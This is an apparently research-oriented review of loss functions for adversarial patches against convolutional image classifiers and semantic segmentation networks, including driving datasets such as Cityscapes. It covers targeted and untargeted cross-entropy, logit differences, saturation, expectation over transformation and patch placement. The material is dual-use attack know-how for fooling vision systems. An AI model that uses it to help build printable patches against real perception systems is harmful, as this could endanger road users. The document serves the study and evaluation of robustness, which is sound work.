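# Loss functions for adversarial patches against convolutional image classifiers

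## What is an adversarial patch, and what does its loss function do?

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised, with no limit on how visible they are, to make a neural network misclassify the image. Most of the networks concerned are convolutional, meaning they pass the image through many layers of small filters, each of which combines a few neighbouring values at a time. A loss function turns the network's output into a single number that measures how wrong the output is, and an optimisation procedure changes the patch in small steps to increase that number. Two attackers with the same network, images and patch size can produce patches of quite different strength because they used different loss functions.

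Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the attack in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, a convolutional image classifier, classified the image as a banana with 97% confidence. When they added a printed sticker to the table, it classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, credits them with the first adversarial patch and lists one concurrent attack, LaVAN, which targeted only digital images.

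### Replacing pixels instead of nudging them

Let x be the image, with every colour value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A mask m of the same size holds 1 inside the patch area and 0 everywhere else, and δ holds the colours of the patch. The patched image is

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where ⊙ multiplies value by value. The first term blanks out the area under the patch and the second fills it in. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, write the attack in this form, and so does the survey by Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*.

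Before 2017, most attacks added a faint perturbation δ to the whole image x, giving x̃ = x + δ, with every entry of δ kept between −ε and ε. Rao and colleagues show an example with ε = 0.03, roughly eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, which a person does not notice. Such an attack needs control of the image data itself, because the perturbation can't be applied to every point of a real scene. A patch is noticeable and covers only part of the image, but the pixels inside its mask can take any colour, and it can be printed. Its other disadvantage is that it has to affect the rest of the picture from where it sits, whereas an attacker who can alter every pixel can change the input exactly where a different label is wanted.

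### One step of the optimisation

Rao and colleagues give the procedure line by line. Without their extra routine for moving the patch, one pass goes as follows.

1. Paste the current patch, which starts as random noise, into the image.
2. Run the network on the patched image.
3. Compute the loss from the network's output and the true label.
4. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch pixels. For each colour value in the patch, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The mask removes everything outside the patch, and the network's weights stay as they are.
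5. Move each patch value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
6. Clip any value below 0 or above 1, so that the patch remains a set of valid colours.

In symbols, steps 4 to 6 are

δ ← clip₀,₁( δ + η · sign(∇L) )

with step size η and with ∇L the gradient with respect to δ. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so that every value in the patch moves by the same amount. Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, use the same rule with η = 0.005, at which rate a colour value needs 200 steps to travel from one end of its range to the other. One consequence bears on the design of losses: multiplying the whole loss by a constant makes no difference to a signed step, while changing the balance between the terms inside it can make a great deal. The clipping looks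 like housekeeping, but Sharma and colleagues report that *DPatch* (2018), an early attack on networks that draw boxes around objects, left it out and so produced a pattern that was not an actual image.

Step 4 assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the network's weights. In a black-box attack, where the attacker has no access to the network's internals, a common approach is to optimise the patch on other networks that the attacker does have and hope that it also works on the target. Brown and colleagues tested this by training a patch on four networks and trying it on a fifth.

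Optimizing a patch against a small classifier can be very quick. Rao and colleagues used plain cross-entropy loss to attack a network that sorts 32 × 32 images into ten classes, with an 8 × 8 patch that they kept away from the centre of the image. Ten iterations, with a few random restarts, raised the network's error rate from 9.7% on clean images to 96.9%.

### From scores to a loss

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

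p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σₖ exp(z(k))

where z(c) is the logit of class c. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class y, that is −log p(y). Suppose that the logits for banana, toaster and notebook are 5, 3 and 1. The softmax gives the banana a probability of 0.87, and the cross-entropy is 0.14. If a patch shifts the logits to 3, 4 and 1, the banana's probability drops to 0.26 and the cross-entropy rises to 1.35. The network now answers "toaster".

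An untargeted attack, such as that of Rao and colleagues, raises the cross-entropy of the true class, and any wrong class counts as success. A targeted attack, such as Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker, raises the log-probability of one wrong class chosen in advance, which is the same as lowering that class's cross-entropy.

What the loss contributes to step 4 becomes plainer if one splits the gradient in two. By the chain rule,

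∇L = Jᵀ · (∂L/∂z)

Here J is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each logit with respect to each patch pixel. It depends on the network and the current patched image. The other factor, ∂L/∂z, is the only part that the choice of loss controls directly. It contains one weight per logit, which sets how strongly that logit influences the patch update. The way the loss distributes these weights decides much of the outcome when there are millions of logits, but matters less when there are only three.

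### Surviving a change of view

A patch optimised for one photograph and one position can fail as soon as the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the changes inside the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), maximises the average of the objective over a chosen distribution of rotations, scalings, lighting changes, noise and so on:

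δ* = argmax E[ L(f(x̃ₜ), y) ]

where f is the network, x̃ₜ is the patched image under a random transformation t, and the average E runs over t. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so each step of the loop draws fresh transformations and differentiates through them. Athalye and colleagues, who were working with subtly altered objects and not yet with patches, 3D-printed a turtle with a texture optimised in this way and took 100 photographs of it from various viewpoints. The classifier called it a rifle in 82 of them and a turtle in two.

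Brown and colleagues adopted the method and extended the average to random training images and positions, which is why their sticker works in scenes not used in training. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. Brown and colleagues likewise needed a much bigger patch for a universal, targeted, black-box attack than other researchers had needed to fool one known network on one image.

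### One label or two million

All the examples so far concern image-level classifiers, which give one label to the whole image. A per-pixel classifier labels every pixel, for example as road, pavement or pedestrian. This task is called semantic segmentation, and driver-assistance research relies on it heavily. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) introduced the standard test bed, a collection of street photographs called Cityscapes.

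For such a network the obvious loss is the same cross-entropy, taken at every output pixel and then averaged. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, write it as

L = (1/|N|) Σᵢ −log pᵢ(yᵢ)

where i runs over the set N of all output pixels, yᵢ is the true class of pixel i and pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to it. This is pixel-wise cross-entropy. The word "pixel-wise" invites confusion, because Shekhar and colleagues and *DPatch* also use it for faint noise added to every pixel of the input. Here it always refers to the output pixels over which the loss is summed. The input pixels that the attacker changes are a separate and much smaller set.

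Shekhar and colleagues place a patch of 200 × 200 pixels on a Cityscapes image of 1024 × 2048. The patch covers 40,000 pixels, or 1.9% of the image, and the attacker wants to change the labels of the other two million or so, which is about 51 labels for every pixel the attacker controls. This ratio somewhat overstates the number of separate decisions, because many per-pixel classifiers compute a coarse grid of scores and enlarge it, as *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2014) did, so neighbouring labels tend to change together. Even so, the list of weights ∂L/∂z now has an entry for every class at every pixel. Pixel-wise cross-entropy puts too much weight on pixels that the patch has already caused the network to mislabel, and too little on pixels that are still labelled correctly. The Jacobian adds another difficulty, because in a convolutional network a patch can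 affect an output only if it lies within that output's receptive field, the region of the input that can influence it.

Brown and colleagues did not expect patches to be very effective against per-pixel classifiers. They argued that an image-level classifier has to identify the most salient item in the image, so a patch can fool it by being more salient than any real object. Sharma and colleagues describe that account as since invalidated. Since a per-pixel classifier does not have to choose one item, Brown and colleagues predicted that it would label a toaster patch "toaster" and that the rest of the image would be unaffected. That was a reasonable prediction for a patch whose loss did not include the rest of the image. Nesti and colleagues and Shekhar and colleagues included the surrounding pixels in the loss, and their patches changed labels well outside the patch. Nesti and colleagues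 still judged per-pixel classifiers harder to fool than image-level ones, and in their outdoor test with a printed poster, the distant parts of the scene kept their labels. In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) call research on applicable patches for semantic segmentation scarce.

### Keeping score

One can measure an attack on an image-level classifier by counting wrong answers, but the standard score for a per-pixel classifier is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For a class such as traffic signs, the intersection is the set of pixels that the network correctly labels "sign", and the union is the set of all pixels that are labeled "sign" or belong to a sign. If an image has 1,000 sign pixels and the network finds 900 of them but also labels 200 other pixels "sign", the score for that class is 900/1,200, or 0.75. The mIoU is the average of these scores over all classes,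 and a lower value means a stronger attack.

An attacker cannot simply run the loop on mIoU itself, because mIoU depends only on which class ranks highest at each pixel. A tiny change to the patch usually doesn't change the top class at any pixel, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Cross-entropy is a smooth but imperfect substitute. Because mIoU averages over classes rather than pixels, wiping out a rare class can lower it as much as wiping out the road, a effect that cross-entropy, which averages over pixels, doesn't capture. mIoU is also insensitive to fine detail. The 2016 version of *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* includes a test in which the true labels, shrunk by a factor of eight and enlarged again, still scored 96.4 out of 100 against the originals. A patch that only roughened the outlines of objects would therefore hardly lower the score.

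Any patch, optimised or not, hides part of the scene, and this accounts for some of the fall in mIoU. Experimenters therefore measure a random-patch baseline, which is the score with an unoptimised patch of the same size pasted in. Nesti and colleagues report this baseline for ICNet, a fast per-pixel classifier that scores 0.78 on clean Cityscapes images. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) makes the same comparison for image-level classifiers.

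| Patch size (pixels) | Share of image | mIoU, random patch | mIoU, optimised with EOT | mIoU, optimised without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 × 300 | 2.1% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 200 × 400 | 3.8% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 300 × 600 | 8.6% | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The middle-sized patch without EOT lowers the network's score by 0.33 from the clean score. A random patch lowers it by 0.11, so optimisation accounts for only 0.22 of the drop, and the proportion is about the same for the other two sizes. The random-patch baseline doesn't measure occlusion alone, because a block of random noise is unusual in a street scene and may itself disturb the network. It is still the right zero point for comparing losses, because any effect of a better loss has to appear as a score below the random-patch figure. The network's scores are consistently lower for patches without EOT because optimising a patch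 for one fixed position and no noise is easier.

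## Which losses are used when the classifier gives one label to the whole image?

Most patch attacks on image-level classifiers maximise one of three quantities: the log-probability of the wrong class y′ that a targeted attacker wants, the cross-entropy of the true class, or the difference between two logits. All probabilities and logits in the formulas below are those of the patched image.

### The three objectives

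Brown and colleagues made their toaster sticker with targeted cross-entropy:

maximise E[ log p(y′) ]

Here E is the average used in expectation over transformation. Because the probabilities add up to one, the attacker can raise p(y′) by increasing the target's logit or decreasing the logits of the other classes, and a gradient step does both.

Rao and colleagues used untargeted cross-entropy, and they optimised the mask m (the patch's position) along with its colours δ:

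maximise over δ and m: −log p(y)

A gradient step can't move a mask made of zeros and ones, so the algorithm searches for the patch's position by trial. After each colour update, it tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right. It keeps the shift that raises the cross-entropy most, or leaves the patch in place if none raises it. This takes five times as many forward passes through the network as keeping the patch fixed. A faster version tries one random direction and takes twice as many passes as a fixed patch.

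The third objective comes from Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, who worked directly on the logits:

maximise z(y′) − z(y)

This raises the target class's logit and lowers the true class's. The paper's stated reason for using logits, the values before the softmax, is that they decouple the classes and speed up convergence. The algorithm printed in the paper differs from the formula in two ways. It subtracts the logit of the current highest-ranked class instead of the true class's, which would leave no gradient once the target ranked highest, unless "highest" excludes the target. Its update also has the opposite sign. The formula is therefore the better starting point for reimplementing the attack.

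Karmon and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a convolutional classifier, with a 42 × 42 patch near a corner of a 299 × 299 image, covering about 2% of the pixels. They first made a separate patch for each image and position, and let its values go beyond the range of valid colours. In 79% of the configurations they tried, the network gave the target class a probability of at least 0.9, and in 98% it gave some wrong label. Moving such a patch by a single pixel restored the original label. To make patches that work on other images and in other positions, they drew a random image and position at every iteration. With valid colours only, these patches made the target the top class in 74.1% of tests on new images, but with a probability of at least 0.9 in only 28.3%.

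With the same loss, success depended heavily on the target class. On pictures of bananas, the success rate was 98% for the target "baseball" and 6% for "volcano". Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can more easily imitate a class with local structure, such as the stitching and texture of a ball, than one defined by its overall shape. They used the logit difference in all these experiments, so their results don't measure whether it works better than cross-entropy.

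### Saturation

The theoretical case for logit differences rests on saturation, the shrinking of the cross-entropy gradient when the network is very confident. For untargeted cross-entropy, the derivatives with respect to the logits are

∂L/∂z(y) = −(1 − p(y))  and  ∂L/∂z(k) = p(k) for every other class k

If the network gives the true class y a probability close to 1, then 1 − p(y) is close to 0, and so is p(k) for every other class k. The patch therefore receives almost no gradient when it is furthest from changing the predicted label.

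With targeted cross-entropy, by contrast, the weight on the target's logit is 1 − p(y′), which is close to 1 while the attack is failing and shrinks only after it has succeeded. Suppose the logits for banana, toaster and notebook start at 12, 4 and 2, which gives banana a probability of 0.9996. The patch later shifts them to 2, 10 and 3, which gives toaster a probability of 0.9988. With toaster as the target, the weights on the banana and toaster logits are as follows.

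| Objective | Banana, start | Toaster, start | Banana, later | Toaster, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | −0.0004 | +0.0003 | −0.9997 | +0.9988 |
| Targeted cross-entropy | −0.9996 | +0.9997 | −0.0003 | +0.0012 |
| Logit difference | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

At the start of optimization, targeted cross-entropy is almost identical to the logit difference, but a plain gradient step on untargeted cross-entropy is about 2,600 times smaller than a step on the logit difference.

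How much this matters depends on the kind of step. With one image, the small factor 1 − p(y) multiplies the entire untargeted gradient, so it has no effect on the signed steps that Rao and colleagues took, which helps explain why plain cross-entropy worked so well for them. Taking the sign doesn't help, however, once the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, as Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*.

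Ozbulak and colleagues compared the losses directly, using targeted attacks that could alter every pixel of the image. Their results therefore concern whole-image perturbations, not patches. For each loss they generated 1,000 adversarial images against ResNet-50, another convolutional classifier, and scaled every step so that all the losses changed the image by the same total amount. They counted the iterations before the network first predicted the target.

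| Loss | Mean iterations | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 55 | 28 |
| Target logit alone | 80 | 47 |
| Logit difference | 95 | 52 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 116 | 52 |

Cross-entropy was the fastest and needed the least total perturbation, despite its reputation for saturating. This is consistent with the weights above, because a targeted attack starts where the weights for targeted cross-entropy are largest. Ozbulak and colleagues attribute its speed to lowering the current class's score while raising the target's. That explains why it was faster than the target logit alone, but not why it was faster than the logit difference, which in theory also does both.

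The ranking also depends on how the gradients are scaled. When Ozbulak and colleagues instead multiplied every gradient by the same constant, the signed version needed the fewest iterations, 80, compared with 114 for ordinary cross-entropy, because signed steps are larger under that rule.

After the label had changed, cross-entropy's gradient faded and the target's logit stopped rising, while the logit losses kept increasing it. This weakness doesn't affect an attacker who only needs the wrong label on a known network, but it may make the patch less effective on a different network. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that targeted whole-image perturbations made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG16 much more often when the attacker maximised the target's logit instead of using cross-entropy.

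Logit losses pose their own problem in untargeted attacks because the attacker has to choose which wrong class to raise. The usual loss is the margin, max z(k) − z(y), where the maximum is over all wrong classes k. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) gives a toy example with one input value and three classes. Only one of the two wrong classes can overtake the true class within the permitted range, and whether an attack using the margin finds that class depends on the starting point. In an extreme version, this attack succeeds 25% of the time with two starts, while running the attack once on each logit difference z(k) − z(y) succeeds every time.

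*LP-BFGS attack* (2022) compares cross-entropy with two logit-based losses when the attacker may change only a limited number of pixels. Cross-entropy was the weakest of the three on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images in ten classes, but the order reversed on the larger ImageNet photographs, so these results do not establish a general ranking of the losses.

### Why a growing loss means progress

With one label per image, cross-entropy closely tracks the attacker's goal. If the loss is below log 2 (0.69), the true class has more than half of the probability, so the predicted label must be correct. If the loss is above log K, where K is the number of classes, the true class has less than 1/K of the probability, so some other class must rank above it. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, log K is 6.9. Between these two thresholds, the label depends on how the remaining probability is distributed, but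 a higher loss always means a lower probability for the true class.

Rao and colleagues keep the patch from whichever iteration had the highest cross-entropy. Once the label is wrong, increasing the loss further may be unnecessary, but it doesn't weaken the attack on other outputs, because the classifier gives only one label. A per-pixel classifier gives millions of labels, so its average loss can rise while the number of wrong labels stays the same.

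A milder version of the problem arises when one patch has to work on many images, because the loss is then averaged over them. Untargeted cross-entropy weights each image's gradient by 1 − p(y), which is smallest where the network is still confidently correct. Taking the sign of the averaged gradient doesn't fix this, because it removes only a factor common to all images, and these weights differ between images. Targeted cross-entropy weights each image's gradient by 1 − p(y′), which is largest where the patch is failing. This is a good reason to choose a target for a universal patch, even if any wrong label would do.

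### Terms for appearance

Recent attacks often add terms that make the patch less conspicuous. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, minimise

w₁ · CE(y′) − w₂ · CE(y) + w₃ · D

where CE is the cross-entropy of the class in brackets and D measures how visible the patch is. D averages the colour changes inside the patch, and a change counts for more in smooth areas, where people notice it, than in textured ones. The first two terms look new but are closely related to LaVAN. Each cross-entropy is the logarithm of the softmax total minus a logit, and with equal weights the total cancels:

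CE(y′) − CE(y) = z(y) − z(y′)

Minimising this is the same as maximising LaVAN's logit difference.

Dutta and Zhang tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with "toaster" as the target and a patch covering 14% of the image. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of the images against ResNet-50. In a study, 28 participants picked out the patched image in only 4.2% of cases.

The visibility term seems to have contributed little to this. Dutta and Zhang tested it on Swin Transformer Base, which is not a convolutional network. As they raised w₃ from 0 to 13, the success rate stayed between 98.8% and 99.1%. The patch's structural similarity to the original pixels (1 means identical) stayed between 0.943 and 0.946. They take the small initial rise as support for the term, but a difference in the third decimal place is weak evidence.

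The change to the optimisation step mattered far more. The new rule averages the gradient over the three colour channels, which preserves each pixel's base colour, and makes larger changes where the image is textured. Replacing it with Adam, a standard optimiser, lowered the similarity from 0.97 to 0.13 and raised the success rate slightly, from 99.4% to 100%.

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, claim a much larger effect for their additional terms. They train a generator network that takes an ordinary picture, the seed, and turns it into a patch. The title calls this a conditional GAN (generative adversarial network), although the published loss has no term for a discriminator, the second network that a GAN trains to tell generated images from real ones. The loss has three terms:

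- the targeted cross-entropy of the patched image
- the distance between patch and seed, pixel by pixel
- the distance between patch and seed in the internal features of VGG16

Kazoom and colleagues removed loss terms one at a time and measured the success rate for three ways of placing the patch. One of these uses Grad-CAM, which maps the image regions that contribute most to a class's score.

| Terms in the loss | Centre | Random | Grad-CAM peak |
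|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 75.6% | 74.4% | 73.8% |
| Cross-entropy and pixel distance | 74.9% | 72.1% | 75.7% |
| Cross-entropy and feature distance | 75.4% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| All three | 99.9% | 97.9% | 99.99% |

Oddly, neither distance term helps by itself, but the two together add about 25 percentage points. It's also surprising that keeping a patch close to a given picture would make it a better attack, since any such constraint leaves the attacker fewer patches to choose from.

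One possible explanation is that the seed already resembles the target class. With only the pixel distance in the loss and no adversarial term, 15% to 18% of the patched images received the target label, far more than expected for an unrelated picture among 1,000 classes. If so, the constraint might help the generator keep features that the classifier already associates with the target.

The paper's figures also conflict. The network's accuracy on clean images in this test, 77.9%, matches that of ViT-B/16, a transformer, in the main results. There, the complete attack on ViT-B/16 with a 64 × 64 pixel patch has a success rate of 79.9% at the centre and 87.9% at random positions, compared with 99.9% and 97.9% in this test. If the main results are right, the two additional terms gained about 4 points at the centre, not 24. Only the Grad-CAM figure is the same in both places. The test is therefore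 poor evidence that appearance terms strengthen an attack, and no evidence about convolutional networks.

### Gains from the loss and gains from placement

Several of these attacks also choose where the patch goes, so the effect of a better position can easily be mistaken for the effect of a better loss. The most direct way to separate the two is to move a finished patch without changing it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) does this with ready-made patches from the ImageNet-Patch collection, pasting them at every second pixel in three sizes and recording ResNet-50's predictions. The resulting data set, PatchMap, contains about 110 million of these trials.

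A 50 × 50 pixel patch optimised for the class "plate", covering 5% of the image, changed the label of 39% of correctly classified images when placed at a random position. For 84% of the images, at least one position worked. The patch was the same in both cases, so the loss does not explain the difference. Even when the patch was 10 × 10 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, at least one position worked for each of 69% of the images.

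Finding the best position would take an attacker thousands of network queries per image, so Kimhi and colleagues also tried a shortcut. They ran a per-pixel classifier on the image and put the patch where it covered the most of the recognised object. This raised the success rate from 39% to 46%. Some of that gain must come from hiding the object. Because any wrong label counted as a success, separating this from the adversarial effect would require a baseline with random patches at the same positions.

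The table sets these results beside two others on convolutional networks. The percentages are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Attack | Fixed position | Random position | Chosen position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, traffic signs, 8 × 8 patch on a 32 × 32 image | 12.5% | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| Kimhi and colleagues, ResNet-50, 50 × 50 patch on a 224 × 224 image | 32% | 39% | 46% |
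| Kazoom and colleagues, ResNet-50, 64 × 64 patch on a 224 × 224 image | 50.5% | 8.7% | 99.98% |

Rao and colleagues used the same cross-entropy loss in all three columns, so the rise in error rate from 12.5% to 98.8% is entirely due to position. Most of the rise came from trying several positions, and little from their search procedure. They started each attack 33 times and counted it as a success if any start worked. In the random column, the starts used different positions, which alone brought the error rate to 95.4%. On CIFAR-10, the fixed position already gave an error rate of 99.9%, so better placement could add at most 0.1 percentage points.

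Kazoom and colleagues' gap between 8.7% and 99.98% needs more caution, because their published training procedure always pastes the patch at the Grad-CAM peak. If they tested the same generators at other positions, the low figures may reflect a lack of training at those positions rather than worse positions. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) reports a similar effect, with patches generally working best when the same placement rule was used in optimisation and testing. Placing them in regions important to the network gave only a slight gain that was not statistically significant. That result doesn't contradict PatchMap, since the best position for an individual image can be far better than a random one even if a general placement rule is not much better than random placement.

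There is less evidence that changing the loss alone improves an attack. Dutta and Zhang compared Brown and colleagues' attack, which uses targeted cross-entropy, with LaVAN, which uses the logit difference, on the same ImageNet images with the same target and patch size. Brown and colleagues' attack succeeded 99.1% of the time against ResNet-50 and 100% against VGG16, while LaVAN succeeded 100% and 93.6% of the time. With patches this large, both attacks are close to the maximum success rate, and neither loss is consistently better.

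Kazoom and colleagues list a much wider gap for 64 × 64 patches, 20.9% for Brown and colleagues' attack and 80.1% for LaVAN, but they don't name the network. Both comparisons are between complete attacks, which can differ in more than their losses. A test of the loss alone would change only the loss, keep the network, images, patch position and number of steps the same, and use a patch small enough to fail often.

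## Why does cross-entropy summed over pixels favour pixels that are already wrong?

*TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes early attacks that increased the same cross-entropy loss that engineers reduce when training per-pixel classifiers. In training, it is useful for the worst mistakes to have the largest influence, because they need the largest corrections. They also have the largest influence in an untargeted attack, but the attacker has already changed the labels of those pixels, so making the network more wrong about them gains nothing.

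### Splitting the gradient pixel by pixel

Let ℓᵢ = −log pᵢ(yᵢ) be the cross-entropy at output pixel i, and let zᵢ(k) be the logit of class k at that pixel. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the patch is

∇L = (1/|N|) Σᵢ Σₖ (∂ℓᵢ/∂zᵢ(k)) · ∇zᵢ(k)

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, use this formula to analyse attacks that alter the whole image. The formula has the same two factors as the one for an image-level classifier, but they are computed separately for each output pixel. The factor ∇zᵢ(k) is the pixel's share of the Jacobian and generally shrinks with distance from the patch. The factor ∂ℓᵢ/∂zᵢ(k), the response of the loss, depends only on the pixel's current probabilities, so one can work it out on paper.

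At each pixel, this response is the same as for untargeted cross-entropy on an image-level classifier. It follows from writing the softmax into the loss:

ℓ = −z(y) + log Σₖ exp(z(k))

The logarithm contributes p(k) to the derivative, and the term −z(y) contributes −1 for the true class only, so that

∂ℓ/∂z(k) = p(k) − δ_yk

In this notation, which Croce and colleagues use, δ_yk is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. It is unrelated to the patch δ.

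With a single image and a single label, taking the sign of the gradient makes up for a factor close to zero. A per-pixel classifier has a different factor at every output pixel, and the optimiser sums the contributions before taking the sign, so a pixel with a small factor has little effect on the direction of the step.

### How much one lost pixel weighs

Suppose there are only two classes, road and pavement, and a pixel's true class is road. When the network gives road a probability of 0.9, the derivatives of the cross-entropy are −0.1 for the road logit and +0.1 for the pavement logit. Once the patch lowers that probability to 0.01, they are −0.99 and +0.99. The misclassified pixel therefore contributes about ten times as much to the gradient as a confidently correct one, before multiplication by the Jacobian.

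| Probability of true class | Label | Cross-entropy | Size of derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | correct | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | correct | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | correct | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | wrong | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | wrong | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | wrong | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | wrong | 9.21 | 0.9999 |

Suppose that raising one colour value in the patch would make one already-wrong pixel (correct-class probability 0.01) more wrong, but would make nine still-correct pixels (probability 0.9) more secure. If the Jacobian entries all have size 1, the wrong pixel contributes +0.99 to the gradient and the nine correct pixels contribute −0.9 in total. The sum is +0.09, so a signed step raises the colour value by the full step size η. This makes the network slightly more confident about all nine pixels that the attacker still has to change.

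The weighting does no harm when the same change makes every pixel more wrong. If raising the value did this to all ten pixels, the step would be the same whatever their weights. Neighbouring pixels of one object probably often respond in the same way, so some of the weight on pixels that are already wrong also helps to make the pixels around them wrong.

A pixel's weight on its true-class logit depends on the probability of the true class and does not jump when the predicted label changes. With many classes, a pixel can remain correct at a probability well below 0.5, and its weight is then close to that of a misclassified pixel. Cross-entropy gives little weight only to pixels classified correctly with high confidence. An already-wrong pixel always has a weight of at least 0.5, because some other class is at least as probable as the true one.

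### The bounds for many classes

With K classes, the response of the loss at one pixel is a list g of K numbers, and the natural measure of its overall size is the norm, the square root of the sum of squares:

‖g‖² = (1 − p(y))² + Σ p(k)², summing over the wrong classes k

The sum over wrong classes is smallest when they share the remaining probability equally. For the upper limit, Croce and colleagues use the fact that squaring a number between 0 and 1 can't make it larger. They obtain

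K/(K−1) · (1 − p(y))² ≤ ‖g‖² ≤ (1 − p(y))² + (1 − p(y))

Both bounds rise as p(y) falls to zero, so Croce and colleagues conclude that the most thoroughly misclassified pixels have the strongest influence on the update. They trained networks on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 21 classes including the background. With 21 classes, the norm lies between 0.10 and 0.33 when p(y) is 0.9, and between 1.01 and 1.40 when p(y) is 0.01.

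The upper bound can be tightened. The wrong classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p(y), so their squares add up to at most (1 − p(y))², and the norm lies between 1 − p(y) and about 1.41 times that. At p(y) = 0.9, this lowers the upper bound from 0.33 to 0.14. A pixel at 0.01 therefore weighs as much as 7 to 14 pixels at 0.9, so the two-class figure of ten is a fair guide for any number of classes. It isn't exact, because the norms of two pixels with the same p(y) can differ by a factor of up to 1.41, depending on how the rest of the probability is divided among the wrong classes.

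### Why the loss can rise without a new mistake

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, since −log p(y) keeps growing as p(y) approaches zero. If the attack lowers p(y) from 0.01 to 0.0001 at a pixel that is already misclassified, the summed loss rises by 4.6 but the predicted label stays the same. In the two-class case, lowering p(y) from 0.9 to 0.49 at a correctly classified pixel changes the label but raises the sum by only 0.61. Making one misclassified pixel more wrong can therefore add as much to the loss as changing the labels of seven correctly classified pixels.

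*SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) therefore judges whether an attack has converged by the share of mislabelled pixels, which it calls the MisRatio, rather than by the loss. The loss is also an unreliable way to choose which patch to keep at the end of a run, because the patch with the highest loss may not change the most labels.

As a pixel's prediction gets worse, its cross-entropy grows without bound, while its weight in the gradient levels off near a maximum. With two classes, let d be the wrong class's logit minus the true class's. The cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(d)), which is almost equal to d for a badly mislabelled pixel, so its slope approaches the maximum of 1. The slope of a bounded loss must fall back towards zero as d grows, and Croce and colleagues chose one such loss, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, for this reason. Matyasko and colleagues say that cross-entropy's gradient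 "saturates" on misclassified pixels, meaning that it reaches its maximum, not that it vanishes.

A targeted attack doesn't have this problem in the same form. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, describe patches meant to make one class, such as pedestrians, disappear from the network's output. They replace the label of every pedestrian pixel with "road", or with the label of the nearest pixel of another class, and optimise the patch towards the new labels. If the attacker does this by lowering the cross-entropy of the new label, the pixels where the attack is still failing get the most weight. Similarly, when a targeted patch has to work on many images, the images where it is still failing get the most weight.

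### Tests with faint perturbations

The derivation holds for any change to the input, but most of the relevant experiments used faint changes to the whole image rather than patches. Gu and colleagues attacked a version of PSPNet, a convolutional per-pixel classifier, that had been trained to resist attacks. They tracked the loss from correctly labelled and mislabelled pixels separately, and the mislabelled pixels accounted for most of it. This is weaker evidence than it seems that those pixels also dominate the gradient, because Gu and colleagues plotted losses, not gradients. A pixel whose correct class has probability 0.01 has 44 times the cross-entropy of one at 0.9, but only about 10 times the derivative with respect to that class's logit.

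Croce and colleagues left plain cross-entropy out of their main comparison, citing earlier work in which it performed poorly. Matyasko and colleagues included it among six attacks that they ran in 21 settings, each with 300 steps, one random start and the same optimiser, so that only the loss differed. Cross-entropy came last almost every time, with an average rank of 5.95 out of 6 when scored by pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that the network still labelled correctly.

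Some of their results appear below. The last column is for their own loss, which multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by a changing power of p(y) and so reduces the weight of badly mislabelled pixels for most of the run. UPerNet and PSPNet are both convolutional networks here, but only UPerNet was trained to resist attacks.

| Network and images | Largest change to a colour value | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, Matyasko and colleagues' loss |
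|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC | 4/255 | 92.7% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC | 8/255 | 92.7% | 77.2% | 72.8% |
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC | 12/255 | 92.7% | 53.1% | 30.7% |
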